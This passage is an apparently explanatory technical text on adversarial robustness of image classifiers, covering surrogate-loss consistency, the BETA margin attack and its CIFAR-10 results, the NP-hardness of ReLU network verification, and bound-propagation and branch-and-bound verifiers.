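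Two results from autumn 2026 drop the restriction to a family and allow every possible classifier. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare the most robust classifier for two classes with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest ordinary error. If the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth, the two boundaries lie within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of each other. If it has corners, the distance can grow to the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Robustness then reduces accuracy only slightly, provided the classifier is flexible enough.

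For a finite sample, however, their theorem needs about $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images, with $d = 3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, even $C = 1.5$ gives a number with more than 6,900 digits, ignoring constants.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove central limit theorems for the lowest robust risk that any classifier could achieve on $n$ random examples. As $n$ grows, the random variation of this risk around its own average approaches a normal distribution. They prove this by rewriting the min-max problem as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

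The assumptions are far from practice. The classifier can be any measurable function rather than a network of a given design, and both the minimum and the maximum are computed exactly. The loss is one minus the probability assigned to the correct class, instead of cross-entropy. The transport problem must also have an essentially unique dual solution. Kim and Kwon prove that it does for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports.

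The first theorem also describes how the training value varies around its average, which can be far from the true risk. If all training images of different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, some classifier has zero robust risk on them, however much the true distributions overlap. A second theorem describes variation around the true value, but only for a smoothed version of the problem.

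Elementary statistics are enough to put error bars on one trained network's accuracy, without any of the above. For 74% accuracy on 10,000 fresh test images, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether a better attack would lower the 74%.

### When adversarial training hurts

With too few examples, adversarial training can leave a network less robust than ordinary training would. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang proved this for linear classifiers and directed attacks in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (2023). A directed attack changes only the part of the input that reveals the class, for example by covering up the object in a photograph.

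In a simplified version of their model, one input value carries the signal, $+4$ for one class and $-4$ for the other. All the other values are noise with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can move the signal by 2 towards the wrong class. If there are 16 times as many noise values as training examples, some combination of the noise values will separate the two classes in the training data by chance, with a margin of about 4.

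Training to convergence finds the classifier with the largest margin, which weights each source of evidence by how well it separates the training data. Ordinary training therefore gives the signal and the accidental combination equal weights, 4 and 4. Adversarial training sees a signal of only 2 after the attack, so it chooses weights of 2 and 4. On new data the accidental combination is worthless and only adds noise:

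| Training | Weight on signal | Weight on noise | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

The attack weakened the signal during training, which pushed the classifier towards evidence that doesn't generalise. With enough examples, no combination of noise values separates the training data, so both methods rely on the signal alone and the harm disappears.

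Clarysse and colleagues saw the same effect on small image datasets with visible attacks, such as masks that cover part of the image. With small $\ell_\infty$ changes on CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training usually raises robust accuracy from nearly zero. Ordinary training is still worth checking first when there are a few hundred images and the attack hides the object.

The choice of optimiser can also reduce robust accuracy on unseen data. When many settings of the weights fit the attacked training data perfectly, the optimiser determines which one training finds, a tendency known as implicit bias. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) studied its effect in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*. For linear classifiers, gradient descent tends towards weights with a small Euclidean norm $\|w\|_2$, but the damage from an $\ell_\infty$ attack depends on $\|w\|_1$.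 Weights with $\|w\|_2 = 1$ have $\|w\|_1 = 1$ if only one of them is nonzero, but $\|w\|_1 = 100$ if they are spread evenly over 10,000 inputs. Gradient descent's bias favours neither, although an attack of the same size can change the second classifier's output a hundred times as much.

Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, is instead biased toward solutions with a small $\|w\|_1$. In simulations where only a few inputs mattered, it generalised better under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and its advantage grew with the attack radius. Changing how the network represents its weights can also change the bias, even if the network can still compute the same functions. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental, and nobody knows which bias would be ideal.

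### Robustness to other kinds of change

Training against one norm gives little guaranteed protection against another. On CIFAR-10, a network that is truly robust within 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is guaranteed to resist $\ell_2$ changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual radius of 0.5. Conversely, robustness at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 guarantees $\ell_\infty$ robustness only up to $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.3/255.

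ImageNet networks trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks also become harder to fool with $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, and larger scale appears to help with all three. The web-scale network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* beat earlier robust-accuracy records by 14.2 points for $\ell_2$ and 12.9 for $\ell_1$. But this transfer is unreliable, and Stalder and colleagues point to cases in which adversarial training made a network more vulnerable to changes it had not trained on.

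The dependable way to resist attacks in several norms is to include them all in the inner step, though this loses some robustness to each. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* did this on CIFAR-10 by choosing, at every attack step, whichever of the three norms raised the loss most. The network kept 47.0% accuracy when the attacker could pick the norm separately for each image, compared with 40.6% for the best earlier method.

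## The loss the attack maximises and the errors that count

Robust accuracy is computed by counting errors, but the attack and the weight update both use cross-entropy, because the gradient of the error count is zero almost everywhere and neither step could follow it. Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the error count.

In ordinary training, it is sound to minimise cross-entropy in place of the error rate. Every wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$, so the error rate is at most the average loss divided by $\log 2$. Cross-entropy also has a stronger property called consistency. If training could choose any function, minimising the average loss would also minimise the error rate. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) states that, for two classes, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has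 a negative slope at a score of zero, as cross-entropy does.

The attack maximises the loss, which is an upper bound on the errors, so raising it does not necessarily cause an error. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas an error requires a single wrong class to become more probable than the correct one. An attack can raise the loss by spreading probability over several wrong classes while the correct class remains the most probable.

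Robey, Latorre, Cevher and two co-authors (2023) give an example in the paper on which Cevher's seminar slides are based. A linear classifier takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and gives three classes the scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input $(0, -1)$ belongs to class 1, and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

| Input | Probabilities of classes 1, 2, 3 | Cross-entropy | Answer |
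|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (0, −1) | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.551 | correct |
| Highest cross-entropy, (0, −0.2) | 0.38, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.970 | correct |
| Another allowed input, (0.57, −0.43) | 0.40, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.920 | wrong |

Cross-entropy has only one peak in this ball, so gradient ascent ends at the second input from every starting point. A tester who checked that input would record the original input as robust.

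Cross-entropy cannot be arbitrarily large without a classification error, although Robey and colleagues write that the maximised loss can be. Their claim is true of some other upper bounds on the error. If the correct class is the most probable of $k$ classes, its probability is at least $1/k$, so the loss is at most $\log k$. With ten classes, any loss above $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ therefore means that the example is misclassified. An attack that maximises cross-entropy exactly can then miss only errors in which the wrong class's logit exceeds the correct one's by at most $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. With two classes, it misses none.

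### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues propose giving the attacker the quantity that decides whether an error occurs. Let $z_j$ be the network's score for class $j$, and let

$$M_j(\delta) = z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)$$

be the lead of a wrong class $j$ over the correct class $y$. The network errs when some $M_j$ is positive. The attacker should therefore solve

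$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max_{j\ne y}\ M_j(\delta).$$

If this maximum is positive, the change that attains it causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed change does. At zero, whether an error occurs depends on how the classifier breaks ties. This restates the error-counting problem exactly, and each $M_j$ has a useful gradient.

The defender keeps cross-entropy, which gives a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another one inside it:

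$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max_{j\ne y} M_j(\delta).$$

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. This game is not zero-sum, because the defender lowers cross-entropy while the attacker raises a margin. Mianjy and Arora's reflected loss also gives the two players different objectives, but only for two classes.

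The abstract of the 2023 paper overstates the problem when it says that the usual formulation "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". Suppose that both attacks are exact. If any allowed change causes an error, the margin attack finds one, and the cross-entropy there is at least $\log 2$. The highest cross-entropy in the ball is at least as large. Both training problems therefore bound the robust error from above, and the separate objectives only tighten the bound, from 0.970 to 0.920 in the example. Maximising cross-entropy does, however, lose the guarantee that the attack will find an error whenever one exists.

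Danskin's theorem lets the weight update hold the attacked input fixed only if the attack maximises the same loss that the update lowers. When the objectives are separate, the exact gradient has an additional term for how the attack changes with the weights. Fast-BAT keeps this term, but Robey and colleagues' training loop omits it. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball the omission may matter little, since most input values sit at their limits and a small weight change does not move them.

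### A weakness that remains on the defender's side

Even with exact attacks, minimising the worst-case cross-entropy may not minimise the robust error. Suppose there are two classes, all inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of one another, and the labels are coin flips. A score of zero everywhere gives the lowest possible worst-case loss, $\log 2$. A classifier that scores $+0.001$ at some inputs and $-0.001$ at the others has a worst-case loss only about 0.0005 above that minimum. But the attacker can always reach an input where the score has the wrong sign, so this classifier's robust error is 100%, compared with 50% for a classifier that always answers "class 1".

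*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proves that no convex margin loss is consistent under attack. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) shows that a loss is consistent under attack exactly when, with both labels equally likely, some nonzero score has a lower average loss than a score of zero. A convex loss can't meet this condition, because the average of its values at $a$ and $-a$ is never below its value at zero. Separate objectives don't help, because with two classes the margin attack and the cross-entropy attack have the same solutions.

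The failure is probably rare. According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), a surrogate is consistent for data with a probability density whenever the best robust classifier is unique in a suitable sense. In the coin-flip example, the best classifier is not unique because "always class 1" and "always class 2" are equally good.

### The BETA algorithm

Robey and colleagues call their attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". For one image with label $y$, it works as follows:

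1. For each wrong class $j$, draw a random starting change $\delta_j$ from the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of $M_j$ at $x+\delta_j$ and move $\delta_j$ uphill with a standard optimiser such as RMSprop, which adapts the step size for each input value.
3. Project $\delta_j$ back into the allowed set, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ steps.
4. Compare the final margins and return the change with the largest one.

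BETA training then computes the cross-entropy at that one attacked image and updates the weights. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, so running ten attack steps for each takes 90 passes. The weight update adds one more, for a total of 91, about eight times the 11 passes of ten-step PGD training. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same attack would take 9,990 passes per image.

Robey's thesis lists this as a limitation, because training discards all but one of the attacks it computes. The 2023 paper describes a variant that keeps them all and weights the loss at each attacked image by $e^{\mu M_j}$, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1. Two attacks with equal margins then get equal weight, and a larger $\mu$ concentrates the weight on the strongest attack.

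### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained an 18-layer network at a radius of 8/255. PGD training showed the usual robust overfitting, but with BETA, accuracy on attacked test images stayed nearly level after the first cut in the learning rate. The table compares the checkpoint that early stopping selected ("best") with the final one ("last"). MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified examples differently from correctly classified ones.

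| Training method, attack steps | Clean, best (%) | 40-step PGD, best / last (%) | Auto-PGD, best / last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.71 | 45.91 / 39.45 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.64 | 47.76 / 42.92 | 43.34 / 41.33 |
| MART, 10 | 78.80 | 48.41 / 41.55 | 45.00 / 42.90 |
| BETA, 5 | 87.02 | 43.94 / 42.56 | 41.44 / 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 | 85.37 | 45.22 / 45.00 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 | 82.11 | 49.20 / 48.70 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

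With early stopping and ten steps, BETA and PGD training are tied under Auto-PGD, though BETA's clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. BETA has a clear advantage at the end of training, but its size is uncertain because it is 5.5 points under PGD and only 1.5 under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD is normally the stronger attack, but the final PGD-trained network was more accurate under it than under plain PGD, so Auto-PGD must have missed some errors. The BETA networks were not tested with the full AutoAttack.

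BETA worked well for testing trained networks. On nine networks from the top of RobustBench, 30 steps of BETA from a single start gave accuracies within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, in about a fifth of the time on average. The strongest network's accuracy was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack, a difference of nine images out of 10,000. But AutoAttack's own targeted component, also limited to 30 steps, did at least as well as BETA on every network. The comparison also did not include networks with masked gradients, where AutoAttack needs its other components.

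### The guarantee needs an exact maximiser

The margin of a deep network is non-concave, like its cross-entropy. Subtracting 1.5 from the earlier one-dimensional loss, which has peaks of height 1 and 2, gives an example margin for a wrong class, with peaks of height $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Only the higher peak is an error, but 62.5% of random starts still climb the lower one. BETA uses one start per class, so it would miss the error just as often. An algorithm that always found the largest margin would also solve the NP-complete verification problem of deciding whether the ball contains any error.

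Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, had already introduced an attack on one wrong class at a time. They showed that it finds the optimum if the network is linear across the ball, because each $M_j$ is then linear and gradient ascent reaches its single peak value. The maximum of several linear functions can be V-shaped, with a peak at each end, so an attack on all classes together may climb to the lower peak. On a million random linear classifiers with three classes, such an attack with two starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an error within reach, while the attack on one class at a time succeeded on all of them.

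Gowal and colleagues prove that an algorithm finds the best attack on a linear network. For nonlinear networks, they state that the advantage over ordinary PGD "cannot be proven", and they construct cases where PGD does better. Robey and colleagues present their result as an extension of this theorem to arbitrary networks, but it assumes that the best attack has already been found instead of proving that an algorithm finds it.

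The measurements are consistent with this. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which is nearly linear around its inputs, attacking one class at a time lowered accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation. On their MNIST network, which is far from linear, ordinary PGD was stronger, lowering accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for attacking one class at a time. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise found that a margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching between the two losses within one run gave a stronger attack than either alone.

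### Whether the gains justify the cost

Attacking each wrong class separately is worth the computation in evaluation, and AutoAttack already does it. The case for training this way, as BETA does, is much weaker, because PGD training with early stopping reaches the same robust accuracy with about an eighth of the computation.

The baselines were also low. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network of nearly the same design with ten-step PGD. Its best checkpoint kept 47.51% accuracy under the full AutoAttack, which is higher than the accuracy of any network in the table under Auto-PGD alone.

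Wang, Li and colleagues' results also count against Robey and colleagues' explanation of robust overfitting, which attributes it to the attacker's surrogate loss. Wang, Li and colleagues kept the cross-entropy attack, cut the learning rate less sharply, and added a penalty that pulls the network's outputs towards those of a copy whose weights are a running average of its own. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.13% at the best checkpoint and 51.22% at the end of training, while in plain PGD training it fell from 47.51% to 42.31%. Robust overfitting also disappeared when they never cut the learning rate, and it shrank when they strengthened the attack after the cut. BETA may therefore help only because it searches more thoroughly. Training against cross-entropy PGD with nine restarts would test this, since it takes the same computation as BETA.

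Earlier attempts to train on margin attacks had mixed results. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), replacing the cross-entropy attack with a margin attack lowered robust accuracy from 50.80% to 48.79%. The margin-trained network looked better under a weaker test, at 54.72%, which suggests gradient masking. That attack targeted only the highest-scoring wrong class, whereas BETA targets each wrong class separately, so the result is not a direct test of BETA. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found that a margin attack helps one-step training more than multi-step training. There is better evidence for using cross-entropy in the weight update. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), using a margin-based loss for both the attack and the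 weight update did not improve robustness.

No one seems to have independently replicated BETA's training results by late 2026, but other papers have also given the attacker and defender separate objectives. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives the attacker its own objective and compares several bilevel methods, which generally did better than PGD training and TRADES. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking and a defending language model with different rewards.

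## Proving that a trained network is robust

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A verifier has to settle the matter, one input at a time. For an input $x$ with label $y$, it looks at the smallest lead that the correct class has over any wrong class, anywhere in the allowed set:

$$m(x) = \min_{\delta\in S}\ \min_{j\ne y}\ \big[z_y(x+\delta) - z_j(x+\delta)\big].$$

If the minimum $m(x)$ is positive, no allowed change to the input alters the answer, and the input counts towards certified accuracy. If $m(x)$ is negative, some allowed change causes an error. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes verification as finding the sign of this minimum.

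Anyone can confirm that a network makes an error by running it once on the attacked input, but no known kind of robustness proof is comparably short for every robust network and input.

### Why the problem is hard in general

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input in one given range that produces an output in another. Their proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. The problem is to decide whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "A or B or not C", is true.

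The proof had a flaw. Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added ReLU units to force each input close to 0 or close to 1. An input of one half passes their test as well. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired this and found a simpler construction with a single hidden layer. Each of the $n$ variables becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and the network computes

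$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|x_i - \tfrac12\big| \;-\; \sum_{\text{clauses } c} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - s_c(x)\big).$$

Two ReLU units compute each absolute value. The term $s_c$ adds $x_i for every unnegated variable in the clause and $1 - x_i$ for every negated one. The first sum is at most $n/2$, and equals $n/2$ only when every input is 0 or 1. For such inputs, the second sum subtracts 1 for each false clause. So $F$ can reach $n/2$ exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true.

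For the single clause "A or B or not C", $s_c$ is 0 and $F = 1.5 - 1 = 0.5$ when A and B are false and C is true. Making A true raises $s_c$ to 1 and $F$ to 1.5, which is $n/2$.

This problem can be written as a robustness problem. The inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1 form an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius one half around the point where every $x_i$ is one half. Let the correct class have the constant score $n/2$ and the only wrong class have the score $F$. The smallest margin is then zero if the formula has a solution and positive if it has none, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

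The difficulty comes from the ReLU units. Once we fix which units are active (positive input) and which are inactive, the network is linear, and linear programming finds the smallest margin in polynomial time. But $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. Sälzer and Lange prove that the general problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias is one of three values (one negative, one zero and one positive). *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that hard cases would remain even if the weights contained a little random noise.

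Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time verifier can handle all of them unless P equals NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on his blog, Computational Complexity.

Some sharper claims are no longer supported because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, $n$. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that runs in $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ time, times a polynomial, as described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). One affected result is about verifying networks with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $n$ units, which takes about $n^d$ steps if the verifier lists all the linear pieces. *Parameterized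 Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) used the hypothesis to show that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible, which may still be true but would need a different proof.

The refutation doesn't make verification faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer can store.

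### Interval bound propagation

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many individual inputs are easy to verify. For those, a rough bound on the network's output is often enough to prove robustness. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the quickest way to compute such a bound. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer.

Suppose the values entering a layer lie in a box with centre $\mu$ and half-widths $r$. A linear layer with weight matrix $W$ and bias $b$ turns these into

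$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The new limits are $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$. A ReLU layer never decreases, so it is enough to apply ReLU to both limits. The whole calculation takes about as long as two ordinary passes.

The earlier loss on which PGD failed, $L(\delta) = -\delta + \mathrm{ReLU}(4\delta - 1)$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, shows how the method works and why its bounds are loose. The inner term $4\delta - 1$ has centre $-1$ and half-width 4, so it lies between $-5$ and 3, and its ReLU lies between 0 and 3. The other term, $-\delta$, lies between $-1$ and 1. Adding the two upper limits bounds the loss above by 4.

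The true maximum is 2, and an unlucky PGD run returns 1. The interval bound is too high because interval arithmetic ignores that both terms depend on the same $\delta$. It adds the maximum of each term, but $-\delta$ equals 1 only at $\delta = -1$, and the ReLU term equals 3 only at $\delta = 1$.

Suppose the network makes an error only where this loss exceeds 2.5. The input is then robust, but neither PGD nor the interval bound proves it. PGD finds no error but could have missed one, and the interval bound of 4 is above the 2.5 threshold.

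These errors build up with depth. For example, a layer that rotates two values by 45 degrees has weights of absolute value 0.71, so the interval calculation widens the box by a factor of 1.41. After seven such layers, the box is 11.3 times as wide as the first one. The true set is still the original square, only rotated, and would fit into a box 1.41 times as wide as the first one.

### Linear bounds and splitting

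Splitting the problem into cases can tighten the bound. In the example, the ReLU unit switches on at $\delta = 0.25$. Below that point the loss is $-\delta$, which is at most 1. Above it the loss is $3\delta - 1$, which is at most 2. The exact maximum is the larger of these bounds, which is 2.

Interval bounds alone would have needed a second split. In the upper half, $-\delta$ is at most $-0.25$ and the ReLU term is at most 3, so the interval bound is 2.75, still above 2.5. Splitting that half again at $\delta = 0.625$ lowers the bound to 2.375 and completes the proof. This is quick with one input, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would create $2^{3072}$ pieces, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on ReLU units instead.

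The other way is to bound each unit by a linear function of its input instead of a constant, so that the connection to $\delta$ survives. If a unit's input $z$ lies between a negative limit $l$ and a positive limit $u$, the unit is called unstable, because it may be active or inactive. A straight line through the two end points bounds it from above:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

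With $l = -5$ and $u = 3$, the line is $1.5(\delta + 1)$, so the loss is at most $0.5\delta + 1.5$, which is at most 2. The linear bound is exact here without any split, because there is only one unit and the line touches the ReLU at both ends of the interval.

Two units are enough to make linear bounds fall short. Let

$$h(\delta) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\delta) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta - \tfrac12),$$

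again with $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1. This function rises to 0.5 at $\delta = 0.5$ and then falls back to zero. The interval bound is 1. For a linear bound, the first unit gets the upper line $(\delta+1)/2$. The second has a minus sign, so it needs a lower line, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge \alpha z$ is valid for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 gives a total bound of 1, a slope of 1 gives 3, and the best slope, one quarter, gives 0.75.

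Splitting on the first unit closes the remaining gap. If $\delta$ is negative, both units are inactive and $h$ is zero. If $\delta$ is positive, the first unit is exactly $\delta$, only the second is unstable, and a slope of one half gives a bound of 0.5. The verifier closed the gap without also splitting on the second unit, so it examined two cases instead of all the combinations, and practical verifiers depend on such reductions.

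### From bounds to exact answers

Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake applied mixed-integer programming to the problem in a paper published in 2019. This is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable unit $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ gets a switch $a$ that is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge z,\qquad y \le u\,a,\qquad y \le z - l\,(1-a).$$

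If $a = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $y = z$. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $y = 0$. Together with the linear layers and the limits on $\delta$, these constraints describe the network exactly, so a general-purpose solver can compute the smallest margin. The solver first lets each switch take fractional values, which gives the straight-line bound above. It then fixes switches to 0 or 1, a few at a time, until the answer is exact.

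Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs by letting the search temporarily violate the ReLU equations. It repairs the violations one by one and splits on a unit only if the repairs keep failing. Earlier tools handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units, while Reluplex proved properties of networks with 300, taken from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. The 300 units have about $10^{90}$ on-off patterns, so the proofs were possible only because the search could ignore most of them.

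Current verifiers mostly use branch and bound. A leading example is α,β-CROWN, which proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Compute a linear bound on the smallest margin over the whole ball, adjusting the slopes $\alpha$ to make it as tight as possible.
2. If the bound is positive, the input is robust.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and split the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.
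4. Bound each case separately. Extra multipliers, the $\beta$ in the name, bring the condition "this unit is active" or "this unit is inactive" into the bound.
5. Discard the cases with a positive bound and keep splitting the others, until none are left, an error turns up or the time runs out.

Given unlimited time, this procedure always reaches the correct answer unless the smallest margin is exactly zero. With a time limit, it can also return "unknown", which counts as a failure in certified accuracy.

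### Networks trained with PGD

Researchers can now attack and verify the same network, and the two results are very far apart for ordinary adversarial training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured this gap on five seven-layer convolutional networks. They took four from CTBench, a certified-training library that provides PGD-trained networks, and trained the fifth, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with PGD and an extra step called EDAC.

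| Data | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Verified among the first ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 0 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 0 |

Melis and colleagues tried to verify the robustness of five networks, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per input. Their procedure first checks that the network classifies the clean image correctly and that AutoAttack fails on it. It then tries interval bounds, two kinds of linear bound and finally branch and bound, moving on only when a method fails. The procedure produced no proofs for any of the networks, so they report the certified accuracy as approximately zero.

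Failing to verify ten inputs cannot alone rule out a certified accuracy of about 20%. Even if a quarter of all inputs were verifiable, ten random ones would all fail about 6% of the time. The result is even weaker evidence at 8/255, because AutoAttack already defeats 58% of the images and only about four in ten could have been verified. Testing 10,000 images at 1,000 seconds each would take up to 116 days.

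The networks may be robust even though their certified accuracy is near zero. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, AutoAttack found errors on about 1% of the digits, and for the rest there is neither a successful attack nor a proof of robustness. The true robust accuracy could be 98% or far lower, and the verifier's failure is consistent with both. But anyone who needs a guarantee for one of these networks can't get it from this verifier within 15 minutes per image.

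### Why these networks resist proof

Much of the difficulty comes from unstable units, which are active for some inputs in the ball and inactive for others. A stable unit is always active or always inactive within the ball, so it behaves linearly and adds no error to a linear bound. Each unstable unit loosens the bound and may double the number of cases to check. With only 20 unstable units, there can be about a million cases, and a verifier that bounds 1,000 cases a second would need about 1,000 seconds to check them all.

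A larger radius makes more units unstable. For example, suppose a first-layer unit covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, 27 values in all, with weights of size 0.2. At a radius of 8/255, the attacker can move the unit's input by up to $27 \times 0.2 \times 8/255 \approx 0.17$ in either direction, so the unit is unstable whenever its input on the clean image is within 0.17 of zero. At 2/255 that distance is 0.04. In later layers the calculated ranges tend to be wider, because the errors of earlier layers feed into them.

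Adversarial training does little to prevent loose bounds and large numbers of unstable units, because it evaluates the loss only at the points that the attack finds. It can lower the loss at those points without fixing either problem.

This may seem to conflict with the finding of Tsiligkaridis and Roberts that the loss of adversarially trained networks is close to linear within the ball. A nearly linear function ought to be easy to bound. But a function can be perfectly simple as a whole even though its parts are not. Consider

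$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i) - x_i\big],$$

with every $x_i$ between $-1$ and 1. The terms cancel, so $N$ is zero everywhere, and no attack can change it at all. A verifier that bounds each unit separately misses the cancellation and gets an upper bound of $n/2$.

Splitting on the sign of one input removes only that input's contribution of one half. To prove that $N$ stays below 0.4, the verifier has to split on all $n$ inputs, giving about a million cases for $n = 20$ and a trillion for $n = 40$. Methods that bound several units jointly can account for this cancellation, but cancellations in a trained network can involve many units across several layers and are much harder to find. Kaulen and colleagues note that, despite considerable progress, hard verification problems often still cannot be solved with reasonable computing budgets.

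### How close attacks come to the truth

When verification succeeds, it limits how many errors an attack can have missed. If the network still classifies 90% of the inputs correctly under AutoAttack and a verifier proves 88% robust, then AutoAttack can have missed errors on at most 2% of all inputs.

Melis and colleagues also trained networks of the same seven-layer design to be verifiable, by including interval bounds in the training loss. For those networks, the gap between accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy was 0.02 percentage points on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.85 points at 8/255 and 3.3 points at 2/255, the largest gap in their five settings. Some of the inputs in the gap are probably robust, but the verifier ran out of time before proving it. AutoAttack therefore overestimated the robust accuracy of these networks by at most a few points, and by almost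 nothing for some of them.

The small gaps are encouraging for the use of attacks to measure robustness, but they were found in networks whose training made them easy to analyse. Tight bounds and successful attacks may both depend on the same regular behaviour, so the gaps may not be as small in networks trained only with PGD.

The best evidence about PGD training itself comes from Wong and colleagues' small MNIST networks. Exact verification proved 96.7% of the test digits robust at a radius of 0.1. Melis and colleagues used the same data, radius and type of training on a larger network with 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, but obtained no proofs in ten attempts. The larger network may well be more robust, so the contrast suggests that verification failed because of its size and structure, and that PGD training can produce real robustness without supplying a proof.

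Other approaches avoid exact verification of an ordinary network. Some change the training so that simple bounds are enough to prove robustness. Randomised smoothing certifies a modified classifier that takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input.

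## Training against a proven upper bound

Certified training keeps the min-max problem but replaces the loss found by an attack, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, with a proven upper bound. A small enough training loss on an image therefore proves that the network is robust at that image.

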